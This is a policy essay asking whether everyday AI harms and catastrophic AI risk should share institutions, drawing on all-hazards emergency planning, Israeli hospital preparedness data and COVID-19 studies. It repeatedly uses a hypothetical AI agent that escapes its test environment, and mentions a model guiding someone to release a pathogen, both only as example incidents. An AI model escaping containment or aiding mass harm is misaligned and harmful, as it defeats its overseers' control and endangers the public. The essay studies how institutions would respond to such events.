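# Should the same institutions handle everyday AI harms and catastrophic AI risk?

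## The all-hazards approach and its application to AI

Governments that build institutions for artificial intelligence have to decide whether the office that takes a complaint about a biased hiring tool should also take the report of an AI agent that escaped its test environment. The complaint comes from a person who lost a chance at a job, while the report comes from a company, concerns a program that can carry out long tasks by itself, and may name no victim. Even if a government assigned the complaint to employment lawyers and the report to a separate team of computer security specialists, both teams would have to receive a notice, judge how serious it is, pass it to whoever can act, and warn other users of the same system.

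Emergency managers, the officials who prepare for floods, fires and chemical spills, have faced a similar question since the 1970s. Most of them use the all-hazards approach, which means they plan around functions that most emergencies need and add what a particular hazard requires. Gregory (2015), in *Reassessing the Effectiveness of All-Hazards Planning in Emergency Management*, reports that most organisations and experts worldwide consider this the most effective method. Writers on AI have separately argued for treating present and future harms together. The two bodies of work can be combined into an argument for joint institutions.

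### Origins in civil defence

For decades the United States kept changing which offices prepared for war and natural disasters. *Coping With Catastrophe*, a 1993 review by the National Academy of Public Administration after Hurricane Andrew, counts half a dozen federal arrangements since 1950. The laws Congress passed after the Alaskan earthquake of 1964, Hurricane Camille in 1969 and other disasters spread responsibility further. By the late 1970s people were discussing "dual use", the idea that resources the federal government had bought to prepare for nuclear attack could also be used in a flood.

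The National Governors' Association took up the subject in 1977. In a report published the next year, the governors complained that federal duties were spread across too many agencies, and asked for a single agency to cover mitigation (reducing a risk beforehand), preparedness, response and recovery. In May 1979 the association published a guide for governors, *Comprehensive emergency management*. The guide's case histories of comprehensive management have made-up outcomes, because most states had not yet tried it. *Hazard Mitigation Planning in the United States* (Jackman and Beruvides, 2013) reproduces the governors' definition of the field, which covers "all risks: attack, man-made, and natural".

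President Carter's reorganisation staff had by then reached a similar view. Despite objections from several federal agencies, they asked Congress to approve a merger, and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) was created on April 1, 1979. It took over civil defence from the Defense Department, disaster relief and flood insurance from Housing and Urban Development, and fire prevention from Commerce. The White House expected the merger to make one official responsible for all these programmes, give the states one point of contact, let resources serve more than one purpose, and save money on duplicate regional offices and data systems. One participant told the Academy that the planners had assumed these programmes were "related, not at their cores, but at their margins".

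This modest claim matters for AI because the case for merging civil defence with flood relief never depended on bombs and floods being alike. However, the savings were a forecast, and the actual merger took far longer than the formal one. In 1993 the Academy still titled its chapter on FEMA "an institution not yet built", and it advised the agency's leaders to overcome internal subcultures by giving every component an all-hazards objective.

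### What an all-hazards plan contains

FEMA's *Guide for All-Hazard Emergency Operations Planning* (1996) justifies the approach by arguing that emergencies have very different causes but much the same potential effects. Earthquakes, floods and hurricanes all force people from their homes, so a town can set up one organisation to find them shelter and food, and adjust it for the speed, duration and location of each hazard. The guide describes eight core functions of this kind: direction and control, communications, warning, public information, evacuation, mass care, health and medical services, and resource management.

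An all-hazards plan consists of a base plan and two kinds of annex. The base plan covers officials' legal authority, who is responsible for what, and the general approach. Each functional annex covers one task, such as warning or evacuation, and lists the people who perform it and their resources. Each hazard-specific annex contains only what is unique to one threat.

FEMA's *Developing and Maintaining Emergency Operations Plans* (2021) contains a good example of how the layers fit together. A county's planners explain in the mutual aid annex how to borrow staff and equipment from neighbouring counties. In the pandemic annex, they note that the neighbours may have nothing to spare because the same disease has reached them. Mutual aid is one of the most common functions in emergency management, but in this example it stops working once the event is large enough.

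FEMA advised against writing a separate plan for every hazard because planners would repeat the same work, and because a plan built on generic functions also helps when something happens that nobody had listed. The 1996 guide illustrates the second reason, since its table of contents marks the attachment on terrorism as "to be developed". In the 2021 edition, the human-caused hazards with their own annexes are civil unrest, cyber incidents and terrorism. AI is not among them, so a planner working from that list would have to handle an AI failure with the generic functions and perhaps the cyber annex.

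The term "all-hazards" causes confusion. Some people use it to mean that planners consider every kind of hazard, while others mean that planners organise their work by common functions. According to an article in Government Technology, many emergency managers believe it means planning for every possible eventuality, which no jurisdiction has the resources to do. Under the approach, they should consider all hazards in a risk analysis, spend their limited planning effort on the risks most likely to affect the community, and build a baseline capacity that they can adapt to unexpected events. Waugh (2004) makes the same point in *The "All-Hazards" Approach Must Be Continued*, explaining that the plans are adaptable and that nobody expects them to fit every conceivable disaster perfectly. Gregory adds that the label can make leaders overconfident if they know little about their plan beyond its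 name.

FEMA wants a single planning document, but with hazard-specific parts rather than one procedure for everything, because some needs are not common to all hazards. Organisations also stay separate under this approach. The fire department, for example, keeps its own instructions for fighting fires, and the plan records how its commanders work with everyone else. All-hazards planning and a merged federal agency arrived at about the same time, but they are different ideas, and a government could adopt a common plan for AI harms without creating a common regulator.

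### Everyday harm, catastrophic risk and the cases between

Everyday AI harm is harm from AI that already occurs often and falls on individuals or groups, such as discrimination, fraud or dangerous advice. For example, an employer buys hiring software that has learned a pattern from past hiring decisions and ranks older applicants lower. Those applicants each lose an interview, and few learn why.

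Catastrophic AI risk is the risk that an AI system contributes to mass death or comparable damage. For example, a model might guide an untrained person through making and releasing a dangerous pathogen. In their reporting rules for AI developers, California and New York set the threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

Many cases fall between everyday harm and catastrophic risk. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, found that researchers who sort AI issues into "near-term" and "long-term" conflate how advanced the AI system is, how far off its effects are, and how certain and how extreme those effects are. A case can be near-term in one of these respects and long-term in another. For example, Prunkl and Whittlestone suggest that algorithms already in use might entrench inequality in ways that are very hard to reverse.

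Fraud raises a different difficulty. If criminals use cloned voices to take $300 each from four million people, the total loss exceeds $1 billion, although each victim's loss is ordinary. The escaped agent raises another difficulty. If engineers catch it within the hour, nobody is hurt, so the event is neither an everyday harm nor a catastrophe. It still deserves attention because a more capable agent might escape the same way.

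Everyday harms may also contribute to catastrophic ones. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the social and political damage from existing AI systems can magnify or complicate other threats to humanity's survival. The paper, presented as a first step, proposes mechanisms by which this could happen but does not estimate how likely they are.

### The shared-capacity argument

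The argument for joint institutions then runs as follows.

1. Most hazards make the same demands on institutions.
2. This holds across scale, from everyday harm to catastrophe.
3. Everyday and catastrophic AI failures share enough causes that people who handle the first learn about the second.
4. A joint institution costs less than two separate ones or gets more practice, and it keeps its capacity for rare events.

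Governments should therefore build institutions for everyday and catastrophic AI harms together.

This version of the argument is a reconstruction. Emergency managers make the claim about common demands and much of the claim about cost, while writers on AI make parts of the claim about shared causes. The best-known proposals for treating AI harms jointly do not present the full argument in emergency-management terms.

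Decades of practice support the claim that different hazards make common demands, at least for response and recovery. Gregory, drawing on earlier work by Zhuang and Bier, notes that the claim is weaker for prevention, because attackers, unlike storms, can see a defence and pick another target. This probably matters more for AI than for floods, since much of AI institutions' work, such as testing models before release, is prevention.

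The claim about cost combines benefits that may not occur together. One is economy of scope, which means that one organisation can do two jobs for less than two organisations would spend. Gregory's examples from emergency management are shared training and a single plan in place of many. Another is practice, since staff who handle notices every day stay quick at it, while staff who wait years for a catastrophe may not. But a joint office could deliver both benefits and still lose its capacity for rare events, for instance if managers save money by cutting specialists who have had no work for three years.

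Opponents hold the distinct-capacity view, that catastrophic events require some capacities that handling smaller events does not build. They can accept that ordinary emergencies have much in common and still reject any of the three later premises.

They may deny that the demands stay the same as events grow. The sociologist E. L. Quarantelli held that everyday emergencies, disasters and catastrophes differ in kind as well as in size, and FEMA's own pandemic example partly supports this view. This is the most damaging of the three denials, because if it is right, a joint office would have spent years preparing for the wrong event.

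Critics of applying the all-hazards approach to AI may deny that everyday and catastrophic failures share enough causes. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) gives reasons on both sides. Solving the safety problems of present systems, such as self-driving cars, could help with far more powerful ones, but a technique that works today and fails to generalise could create a false sense of security. The outcome presumably varies by technique. Even if the causes had nothing in common, a shared intake desk might still be worth having, much as one hospital switchboard takes calls for every ward. A shared incident database would then be harder to defend, because its main purpose is learning.

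Or they may deny that the joint institution saves money or keeps its reserve. In that case, one institution could do both kinds of work, but nobody would have a reason to combine them.

### Proposals to bridge near-term and long-term concerns

Baum (2016), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, reached a similar conclusion about AI, arguing that some actions address the threats from both existing AI and superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. The article described how many AI researchers had reacted badly to talk of superintelligence. Baum was replying to Kate Crawford, a researcher at Microsoft, who had called such talk a distraction from the real problems of existing AI.

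Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, called the two camps "presentists" and "futurists". He proposed instead to distinguish people who develop AI out of intellectual interest from those who develop it for the benefit of society. The second group has reason to care about both present and future effects, and one of the ways he suggested to reconcile the camps is to spread that group's norms among researchers.

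*Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2019) argues that it is a mistake to see near- and long-term issues as disconnected, because they are linked in many ways. Prunkl and Whittlestone partly blame vocabulary for the divide. They cite the computer scientist Oren Etzioni, who used a survey of experts to argue that superintelligence was not coming soon and treated this as a rebuttal of the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose argument did not depend on superintelligence coming soon. They recommend that researchers state which systems and effects they mean and why they prioritize them.

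Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, dealt more directly with government policy. They borrowed from law the idea of an incompletely theorized agreement, in which people settle on a practice while disagreeing about the reasons for it. Someone worried about biased algorithms and someone worried about human extinction could then support the same AI policy without agreeing on which danger matters more.

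On cost, *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) comes closest to the fourth premise. It argues that regulators have to deal with short-term and long-term risks in any case, and that a joined-up approach lowers the risk of inefficient specialisation. It gives no figures. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda that includes plans for a pause in AI development, still lists among its unanswered questions which responsibilities existing institutions could cover and which would need new ones. It adds that institutional questions are outside its authors' area of expertise.

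These are good reasons for researchers to talk to one another and to look for policies that both camps can support. They also give some support to the claim about shared causes, but much less to the claim that institutions face the same demands at every scale. The case for bridging the two camps would hold even if an office that was excellent at handling ten thousand small complaints were useless in a catastrophe. Any support for the claim about scale has to come from research on disasters.

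### Coalitions and attention

The shared-capacity argument is often made alongside the political claim that a broad coalition wins more support, and the two are easy to confuse. Stix and Maas also argue that people concerned with AI's effects could have more influence on policy if they presented a united front. They may well be right, but a united coalition could just as easily lobby for two separate agencies. Votes and budgets would show whether the coalition had won support, but not whether the work of handling everyday harms overlaps with the work of handling catastrophic risk.

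The other is that attention to one risk crowds out the other. Crawford's complaint about distraction is an example, and Prunkl and Whittlestone report the opposite view, that long-term problems are far more important than present ones. If attention is limited, the two risks will still compete for it within a joint institution.

Waugh described such a case in 2004. After the attacks of September 2001, larger homeland security programmes absorbed much of American emergency management. Money went to counterterrorism, and the new offices filled with people who did not know the older programmes or their vocabulary, while local managers pleaded for dual-use funding that would also help with storms and earthquakes. Waugh was writing as an advocate and gave no budget figures. In his account, though, the rare and frightening hazard displaced the familiar ones, a possibility that people worried about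 catastrophic AI risk seldom consider.

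## Which preparations carry over from one hazard to another

The shared-capacity argument assumes that most hazards make the same demands on institutions. Floods and chemical spills require some of the same work, but people disagree about how much, and about whether a town that has prepared for floods is any readier for a spill. Hospitals offer the most direct evidence, because the same staff in the same building handle bombings, poisonings and epidemics, and because researchers have scored how well hospitals prepare for each.

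### Demands created by the hazard and by the response

Dynes, Quarantelli and Kreps (1972), in *A Perspective on Disaster Planning*, drew on seven years of field studies covering more than 100 community disasters. They noticed that many of a community's problems came from its own response rather than from the flood or tornado, so they separated the tasks created by the disaster from those created by the response.

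Agent-generated demands come from the hazard itself, which disaster researchers call the "agent". The paper lists eight: warning, last-minute preparations, search and rescue, care of the injured and dead, food and shelter for survivors, restoring essential services, protection against further danger, and keeping order. Response-generated demands arise once many people and organisations try to help. There are five: communication, continuing assessment of the situation, mobilising people and equipment, coordination, and settling who has authority.

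For example, when a river floods, rescuers need boats to reach people stranded on roofs. If three agencies send boats, someone has to tell each crew which streets the others have already searched. The agencies would need the same coordination if they were digging through collapsed buildings after an earthquake.

Roughly, response-generated demands are common to all hazards and agent-generated demands are specific to one. Warning is an exception. It is on the agent-generated list, but Quarantelli (1994), in *Twenty Criteria for Evaluating Disaster Planning and Managing*, uses it as a leading example of something that works the same way for every hazard. He argues that the messages that persuade people to leave home are the same for a cyclone, a chemical spill, a tsunami or radioactive fallout.

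Dividing warning into steps, as Dynes and colleagues do, mostly resolves the puzzle. Somebody has to detect the danger, pass the information on, and make sure people receive it. Detecting a flood takes river gauges and detecting a gas leak takes chemical sensors, but the same sirens, phone lists and broadcasters can carry both warnings.

A common function is a task that many hazards require, and for which the people, procedures or equipment prepared for one hazard will also work for another with minor changes. Without the second condition, almost any task would count as common. Every emergency requires protecting the staff, for example, but one may call for gas masks and another for vaccines, which are not interchangeable.

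Quarantelli also lists the differences between hazards that matter, including predictability, speed of onset, length of forewarning, duration and scope. He thinks it matters much less whether the cause is natural or technological. Earthquakes and explosions have little in common physically, but neither leaves time to evacuate. Two chemical accidents can need quite different responses, since chemicals may burn, explode, asphyxiate or pollute. He concludes that planning should be generic first, under one coordinating organisation, with special provisions for tasks such as decontaminating an irradiated area. He was writing about disasters, and thought catastrophes needed somewhat different planning.

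### A chemical release and an epidemic

By Quarantelli's criteria, a chemical release and an epidemic differ greatly. A release begins within minutes, affects one district and is usually over in days, whereas an epidemic builds over weeks, spreads across the country and may last for years. Yet a hospital that had prepared only for a release would already have done some of the work needed for an epidemic.

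| Task | Chemical release | Epidemic | What carries over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calling in staff | Extra nurses within the hour | Extra nurses for months | The call list, but not the shift plan |
| Informing the public | Close the windows or leave the area | Avoid contact and watch for symptoms | Spokespeople and channels, but not the advice |
| Coordinating with other hospitals | Send casualties to whoever has beds | Send patients to whoever has beds | The procedure, while anyone has beds |
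| Identifying the cause | Ask the plant, test for toxins | Send samples to a microbiology laboratory | Very little |
| Protecting other patients | Wash casualties before they enter | Isolate patients while they are infectious | Very little |
| Treating the cause | Antidotes, where they exist | Antiviral drugs, and vaccines for prevention | Very little |

The tasks in the upper half of the table are mostly response-generated, while those in the lower half depend on what is making people ill. But even the tasks in the upper half are only partly shared between hazards, and the hospital has to prepare the rest separately.

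Israel's hospitals follow this division as a matter of policy, according to *Evidence-based support for the all-hazards approach to emergency preparedness* (Adini, Goldberg and colleagues, 2012). In every scenario, they use similar admitting sites and, where possible, send each staff member to the same post. They change only the components specific to the hazard, such as isolation facilities for a biological event or decontamination for a toxicological one.

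### Preparedness scores in 24 Israeli hospitals

Adini and colleagues examined whether hospitals that had prepared well for one kind of emergency had also prepared well for others. They compared the preparedness of 24 general hospitals for three scenarios: a mass casualty event, in which many injured people arrive at once; a mass toxicological event, such as a chemical release; and a biological event, such as a pandemic or an attack with a pathogen.

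The checklist had 490 items that an inspector could verify, such as whether the emergency department had at least 15 protective masks immediately available. Of these, 239 applied to all three scenarios and 251 to only one (67 to mass casualty events, 78 to toxicological events and 106 to biological events). A panel of 229 experts helped select the items and rated their importance. Sixteen evaluators from the health ministry and the Home Front Command, the military's civil defence branch, read each hospital's written procedures and then visited it. At least two evaluators independently scored each component, and their scores agreed closely.

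The hospitals' scores ranged from 32 to 100. The study compared the scenarios using Spearman's rank correlation, which equals 1 when two scores put the hospitals in the same order and 0 when the two orders are unrelated. The correlation was .548 between mass casualty and toxicological preparedness, .541 between mass casualty and biological, and .458 between toxicological and biological.

These correlations are moderate. A hospital's rank on one scenario accounts for between a fifth and a third of the variation in its rank on another. The estimates are also uncertain because there are only 24 hospitals, so a measured correlation of .5 is compatible with a true one between about .1 and .75.

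The more useful results come from splitting the checklist into four categories and testing whether a hospital's score in one category for one scenario correlated with its overall preparedness for each of the other two scenarios. This gives six comparisons per category.

| Category | Relationships found with other scenarios | Size of the correlations |
|---|---|---|
| Training and drills | 6 of 6 | .44 to .57 |
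| Written procedures | 3 of 6 | .44 to .58 |
| Staff knowledge | 3 of 6 | .44 to .62 |
| Infrastructure and equipment | 1 of 6 | .51 |

Training and drills carried over to every scenario. Hospitals that had drilled for a chemical release were better prepared overall for a bombing and for an epidemic. Equipment for toxicological events, however, correlated strongly with toxicological preparedness (.749) but not with preparedness for the other two scenarios, as one would expect of decontamination showers. Biological equipment was the only equipment that also correlated with preparedness for another scenario, mass casualty events, perhaps because ventilators are useful in both.

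Staff knowledge of mass casualty events was associated with preparedness for all three scenarios, while knowledge of toxicological events was associated with preparedness for none of them, not even toxicological events. Israeli hospitals know mass casualty events best, and the ministry bases its policy for the other emergencies on them. Written procedures for mass casualty events, however, had no relationship with preparedness for them. Adini and colleagues suggest that experienced staff rely less on written procedures when an emergency is familiar, and that procedures matter most for unfamiliar emergencies.

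In *Measuring healthcare preparedness*, Marcozzi and Lurie (2012) welcomed the study as an important advance. Both were officials at the US Department of Health and Human Services, which was then moving towards all-hazards planning. They took the correlations to mean that the core preparations for one disaster also help prepare for others.

That may be true, but the correlations do not establish it. A well-run hospital probably does everything better, so its drills and its stock of masks would both score highly even if neither helped the other. Adini and colleagues name strong leadership as a possible common cause. The results by category are weak evidence against this explanation, because a manager who improves everything should also have improved the equipment, and equipment scores seldom correlated with preparedness for other scenarios. But equipment may depend more on budgets than on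 managers.

The authors also do not state whether the 239 common items counted towards each scenario's score. If they did, any two scores would share most of their items and would correlate even if the remaining items were unrelated. With equally weighted, independent items, the overlap alone would produce correlations of about .72 to .77. The actual correlations are lower, which suggests that either the authors left the common items out or hospitals hardly differed on them.

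Without them, every remaining item would by definition be specific to one scenario, so shared preparations could hardly explain a correlation between the items, and good management would again be the most likely explanation. Either way, the three headline correlations don't measure how much preparation carries over.

The scores also measure preparation, not patient outcomes. Marcozzi and Lurie called the evidence for much of health emergency preparedness "scant" and noted how hard it has been to link preparedness to deaths and injuries. Quarantelli (1993), in *Human and Group Behavior in the Emergency Period of Disasters*, reported only a "partial correlation" between planning for disasters and managing them well. Some plans are poor, and even a good plan cannot settle in advance the tactical decisions that a particular disaster requires.

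Finally, all three scenarios are of a size that a single hospital might prepare for. The study provides fairly good evidence that drills are worth sharing among emergencies of that size, but no evidence about an emergency that fills every hospital in the country.

### The case for starting from the top hazards

Bodas, Kirsch and Peleg (2020) argue in *Top hazards approach* that all-hazards planning often prepares the public poorly because it relies on an "artificial consolidation" of very different scenarios. They propose that planners rank hazards by local risk, deal with each one differently, and prioritize the highest-ranked. They expect this to keep the cost advantage of all-hazards planning.

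COVID-19 gave critics of all-hazards planning their strongest example. In *The COVID-19 pandemic challenge to the All-Hazards Approach for disaster planning*, Peleg, Bodas and colleagues (2021) argue that the pandemic undermined the approach on five points: early warning, the medical and public health response, reliance on international assistance, the choice of lead agency, and the politicisation of the crisis. They argue that a pandemic has little relationship to other types of disaster and needs "an entirely different way of planning".

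Of the five points, those about early warning and medical response count most clearly against the premise. Detecting a new virus takes laboratories and disease surveillance that no flood agency has, and a hospital cannot treat an infectious patient as it treats a crash victim. The point about a lead agency is also a fair objection to Quarantelli, who wanted one organisation to coordinate planning for all disasters. In a pandemic, that organisation may know much less than the health ministry about the questions that matter.

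International assistance fails for the same reason as mutual aid in FEMA's pandemic example, and it would fail in any hazard that struck many countries at once, so the objection is about scale. Politicisation is not a function, and any long crisis that restricts people's lives could become politicised.

Many governments had pandemic plans as well as all-hazards plans when COVID-19 arrived, which is a larger difficulty for the critics. *The Legacy of the Pandemic Preparedness Regime* (Bourrier and Deml, 2022) describes two decades in which public health officials, at the urging of the World Health Organization (WHO), wrote plans specifically for pandemics, based mainly on influenza.

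When H1N1 influenza spread in 2009, officials found that they had planned for a severe pandemic and had little room to adjust to a milder one. Many later reviews concluded that the response had been excessive. Some countries, including Sweden, then moved towards more generic plans for several kinds of emergency. Bourrier and Deml think that criticism of the 2009 response, together with fatigue and budget cuts after 2008, helps explain why countries were unprepared in 2020. COVID-19 was therefore also a discouraging test of hazard-specific planning.

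There is also evidence that planning for single hazards did harm. *Evolving Disaster Response Practices during COVID-19 Pandemic* examines India, Japan and the Philippines, whose disaster agencies had not fully integrated biological hazards into their systems. When they had to evacuate people during the pandemic, the evacuation centres ran short of tents, face masks, disinfectant, partitions and isolation space. Planners who treat storms and epidemics separately can easily miss the problems that arise when both happen at once.

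Ranking hazards first is a sensible use of limited money where planners have a record of past disasters. Planners in Florida know roughly how often hurricanes come. Nobody has comparable figures for an AI catastrophe, so its rank would depend on whose forecast the planners trusted. For this reason, Quarantelli warned against planning from past disasters. In 1994 he was already telling planners to prepare for new kinds of disaster in computer operations and biotechnology, which a ranking based on the record at that time would presumably have put near the bottom.

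### Whether hazard-specific annexes save the claim

Defenders of the all-hazards approach reply that it never meant treating every hazard identically, since its plans have long had hazard-specific annexes and Quarantelli himself allowed for special provisions. The approach also already ranks hazards by risk, according to Government Technology, so the two camps differ fairly little in practice.

Some defenders give rules for when a hazard deserves its own plan. Charles Sturt University's *Hazard-specific plans*, a teaching text, suggests three grounds: the hazard has unusually complex or specific organisational requirements, it involves many organisations that do not normally take part in emergency management, or people understand it well enough to plan in unusual detail. A pandemic meets at least the first two. Osterholm, in *How to avoid a dangerous hazard in the all-hazards approach*, advises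 companies to go through their existing plan and flag every point where a pandemic would require something different.

Most reviewers since COVID-19 have kept this combination of common planning and measures for particular hazards. Marron, Gilroy and colleagues (2025) recommend it in *A narrative literature review*, for which they read 78 publications to help design Ireland's framework for health threats. ISGlobal's *An All-Hazards Policy Brief Series*, published after the pandemic, argues that health and environmental crises have enough in common for governments to prepare for them in similar ways.

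This reply works as advice to planners, because a county that writes one base plan and adds a good pandemic annex has lost nothing by sharing the rest. As a claim about hazards, though, it may have little content. If defenders of the approach can blame every failure on a missing annex, no event could count as evidence against the claim that "most hazards make the same demands", and that claim would be compatible with hazards having almost nothing in common.

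To keep the claim meaningful, its defenders have to say beforehand which functions will work without special provision. Public communication is an obvious candidate because it is on nearly every list of common functions, but it had mixed results during COVID-19. Marron and colleagues report that officials struggled to communicate while the science was uncertain and the public was receiving far more information than it could sort through. The press office and its channels carried over, but officials also needed experts who could explain what was still unknown about the virus.

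Most preparations can carry over from one hazard to another while the outcome still depends on a few that do not. On the Israeli checklist, 239 of the 345 items that apply to a biological event, or about 70%, are common to all three scenarios. But a hospital could satisfy all 239 and still fail for lack of isolation rooms, because the staff it called in would catch the disease.

### Preparedness indices and COVID-19 deaths

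If general preparedness carries over, places that scored well on it before 2020 should have lost fewer people to COVID-19, other things being equal. Researchers could test this with several preparedness indices, and the early results reflected badly on them. The Global Health Security Index, published in October 2019, ranked the United States and the United Kingdom first and second for preparedness. Bourrier and Deml note that both countries later had some of the worst excess mortality, meaning deaths above the number expected in a normal year.

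*The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* compared countries' deaths up to July 2020 with this index and a second assessment of national health security. The two measures correlated closely with each other (.82) but poorly with deaths (.31 and .37).

In a later study, *The Global Health Security Index*, Goldschmidt (2022) followed major European Union countries and the United Kingdom over time. Early in the pandemic, countries with higher scores on the index had more deaths per head (a correlation of .52). This relationship had disappeared by the end of 2020, and by July 2021 the correlation was −.55. Markovic, Salom and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse*, attribute the early result largely to oversimplified analysis. Highly ranked countries had older populations and earlier outbreaks, and misclassified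 COVID-19 deaths distorted the comparison.

*Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* corrects for two of these problems, incomplete records and differences in age. In the raw figures, the index had no clear relationship with reported deaths over the first 300 days. After the corrections, each additional 10% on the index was associated with a death rate about 10% lower, although zero effect was just within the margin of error. The relationship was stronger at 100 days. Scores for detecting outbreaks showed one of the largest effects, and detection is the part of warning that depends most on the hazard.

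These results hardly test the premise, though they are somewhat reassuring for people who prepare for epidemics. Markovic and colleagues explain that the index rates a country's capacity to deal with infectious disease. If countries with good scores had fewer deaths in a pandemic, that would show that hazard-specific preparation works.

The closest test of general preparedness comes from the United States, where the National Health Security Preparedness Index measures readiness for disasters and large-scale emergencies of all kinds. In *Validity of the National Health Security Preparedness Index*, Keim and Lovallo (2021) compared the 2019 scores of the 50 states and Puerto Rico with their excess deaths from March to August 2020. They found no significant relationship for the whole index or any of its six parts, but added that this does not prove there is none.

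*State-level public health preparedness indices as predictors of COVID-19 mortality outcomes* (Boyce, 2023) used the same index and a second one, and divided March to December 2020 into three periods. In the first period, better-prepared states reported more COVID-19 deaths. In the second, higher scores on one of the two indices were associated with lower excess mortality. The first result probably reflects where the virus arrived early more than any harm from preparing.

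These failures are limited evidence, because all the studies concern one event and a state's deaths also depended on its residents' age and health, its politics, and luck. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, still describe the differences between countries as incompletely explained. The indices may also measure the wrong things, since they mostly record what a state possesses rather than how well its officials use it. Even so, nobody has yet shown, from deaths in a real pandemic, that general preparedness carried over.

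Studies of households have more favourable results. *The Positive Influence of Individual-Level Disaster Preparedness*, which uses FEMA's national surveys from 2021 to 2023, reports that people who had prepared for disasters were more likely to have prepared for a pandemic. But this may be because cautious people tend to prepare for every hazard, much as well-run hospitals do, and not because one preparation carries over to another.

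### What carries over and what does not

Organisational preparations seem the most likely to carry over. Drills have the strongest support, since they were the only category in the Israeli study associated with preparedness for every scenario. Call lists, working relationships with other agencies, agreed lines of authority and channels for public warnings probably carry over too, because they meet demands that the response itself creates. The evidence for these comes from field research on disasters and is better for emergencies that one town or hospital can handle than for larger ones.

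The instruments that detect a hazard, the specialists who identify it, and the equipment or drugs that stop it mostly do not carry over to other hazards, because they depend on the hazard's physical nature. A government that wants them has to pay for them separately for each hazard.

Preparations for AI harms also carry over only in part. An office that keeps an up-to-date list of whom to call at each developer can use it for both a biased hiring tool and an agent that has escaped its test environment, but its investigators cannot use the same methods for both. To show that the hiring tool ranks older applicants lower, they need applicants' records and a statistician. To find out how the agent escaped, they need the developer's system logs and someone who understands computer intrusions.

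Written procedures and staff knowledge carry over partly. In the Israeli results, knowledge carried over from the emergency that staff knew best, while written procedures seemed to matter most for the emergencies they knew least. If the same holds for AI, an office that handles complaints every day should spend its drafting time on procedures for the escaped agent, because its staff will learn the complaints procedure by using it.

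## How catastrophes differ from smaller emergencies

Preparations can carry over across type or across scale. Flood drills carry over across type if they help a town handle a chemical spill of about the same size. Experience from putting out forty house fires a year carries over across scale if it helps a town fight a fire that burns half its streets.

The all-hazards approach depends mainly on the idea that preparing for one type of emergency also helps with other types, which the Israeli hospital study examined too. Some of the objections people raised after COVID-19 were about scale, that is, whether preparing for smaller emergencies helps with larger ones.

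The shared-capacity argument requires everyday and catastrophic harms to be similar in both cause and scale. An epidemic that someone started with an AI model's help has different causes from a complaint about a hiring tool and is vastly larger. An office that handles complaints about hiring tools might learn how to deal with fraud and dangerous advice, and still be no better prepared for the epidemic.

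### Quarantelli's three levels

Quarantelli divided events into everyday emergencies, disasters and catastrophes. An everyday emergency, such as a car crash, is one that local services handle in their usual way. Quarantelli (2000), in *Emergencies, Disasters and Catastrophes Are Different Phenomena*, lists four things that change for organisations in a disaster. They have to work with many unfamiliar groups. Nearly 350 organisations, including 31 fire departments, turned up at one large fire in Canada. They lose some independence, because other bodies may monitor them and give them orders. They apply different standards, so hospitals give each casualty less care and concentrate on spreading casualties among the available wards. And public agencies take over private vehicles, buildings and staff without the usual procedures.

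By 2000 almost all researchers accepted that a disaster is more than a big accident, but fewer had thought about how a catastrophe differs from a disaster. Quarantelli listed four differences in *Disasters and Catastrophes* (1993) and six in *Catastrophes Are Different from Disasters*, an essay he wrote for the Social Science Research Council (SSRC) after Hurricane Katrina.

| | Disaster | Catastrophe |
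|---|---|---|
| Buildings | Partial damage. Mexico City lost under 2% of its housing in the 1985 earthquake. | Damage almost everywhere. Hurricane Hugo destroyed or heavily damaged over 90% of homes in St. Croix. |
| Local officials | Nearly all can do their jobs. | Many cannot. The 2004 tsunami killed practically all medical staff in some Indonesian towns. |
| Neighbouring communities | They send help. | They need help themselves. |
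| Everyday life | It goes on nearby. On the afternoon of the 1994 Los Angeles earthquake, 12,000 people went to the races. | Work, schools, electricity and telephones stop at the same time. |
| News media | Outside interest lasts a few days. | National coverage lasts much longer, with less checking and more rumours. |
| Politics | A symbolic visit from national leaders is often enough. | National leaders become directly involved, and racial and class divisions surface. |

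Most of the practical difficulty arises because the people who would normally help cannot. People who lost their homes in Mexico City moved in with friends and relatives, but in St. Croix the friends and relatives had lost their homes too. After Hurricane Andrew hit Florida in 1992, many police stations, fire stations and medical centres were too badly damaged to use. The small cities of southern Mississippi would normally have expected help from New Orleans, but Katrina had flooded it. In such cases, outsiders have to take the lead, and they often clash with the local officials who remain.

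Suppose, with invented numbers, that a town has 100 firefighters and can borrow 300 from its neighbours. A disaster that requires 350 firefighters is hard but manageable. An event ten times as large requires 3,500. If half the town's firefighters cannot reach their stations, and the neighbours have fires of their own, only 50 are available. An event ten times as large then gives each firefighter eighty times as much work.

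For this reason, Quarantelli measured a loss against the size of the affected community. Losing 50 homes would be a catastrophe for a small village but may not even be a disaster for a large city.

He thought that individuals behave in a catastrophe much as they do in a disaster. They seldom panic, and neighbours help each other. He also thought that even plans for a catastrophe should probably stay as close as possible to everyday ways of working, because people respond better when doing familiar things. This is a point in favour of a joint office, whose staff would use the same forms and contact lists in a crisis as on any other day.

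However, he also found that the differences are larger for organisations and whole societies than for individuals. In a catastrophe, agencies assess the situation more slowly, pass each other less accurate information, and find it much harder to coordinate. Coordination seems to be among the preparations most likely to carry over from one type of hazard to another, so its weakness in catastrophes is a serious problem for the shared-capacity argument.

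These are generalisations from field studies, mostly of storms and earthquakes. Quarantelli gave no threshold at which a disaster becomes a catastrophe, and he acknowledged that researchers had not yet established which differences matter most.

### Hurricane Katrina

Quarantelli called Katrina an almost textbook case of a catastrophe. The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs reports in *Hurricane Katrina* (2006) that the storm devastated 90,000 square miles and killed more than 1,500 people. It flooded 80% of New Orleans. According to anecdotal accounts, only about two-thirds of the city's police officers reported for duty and stayed.

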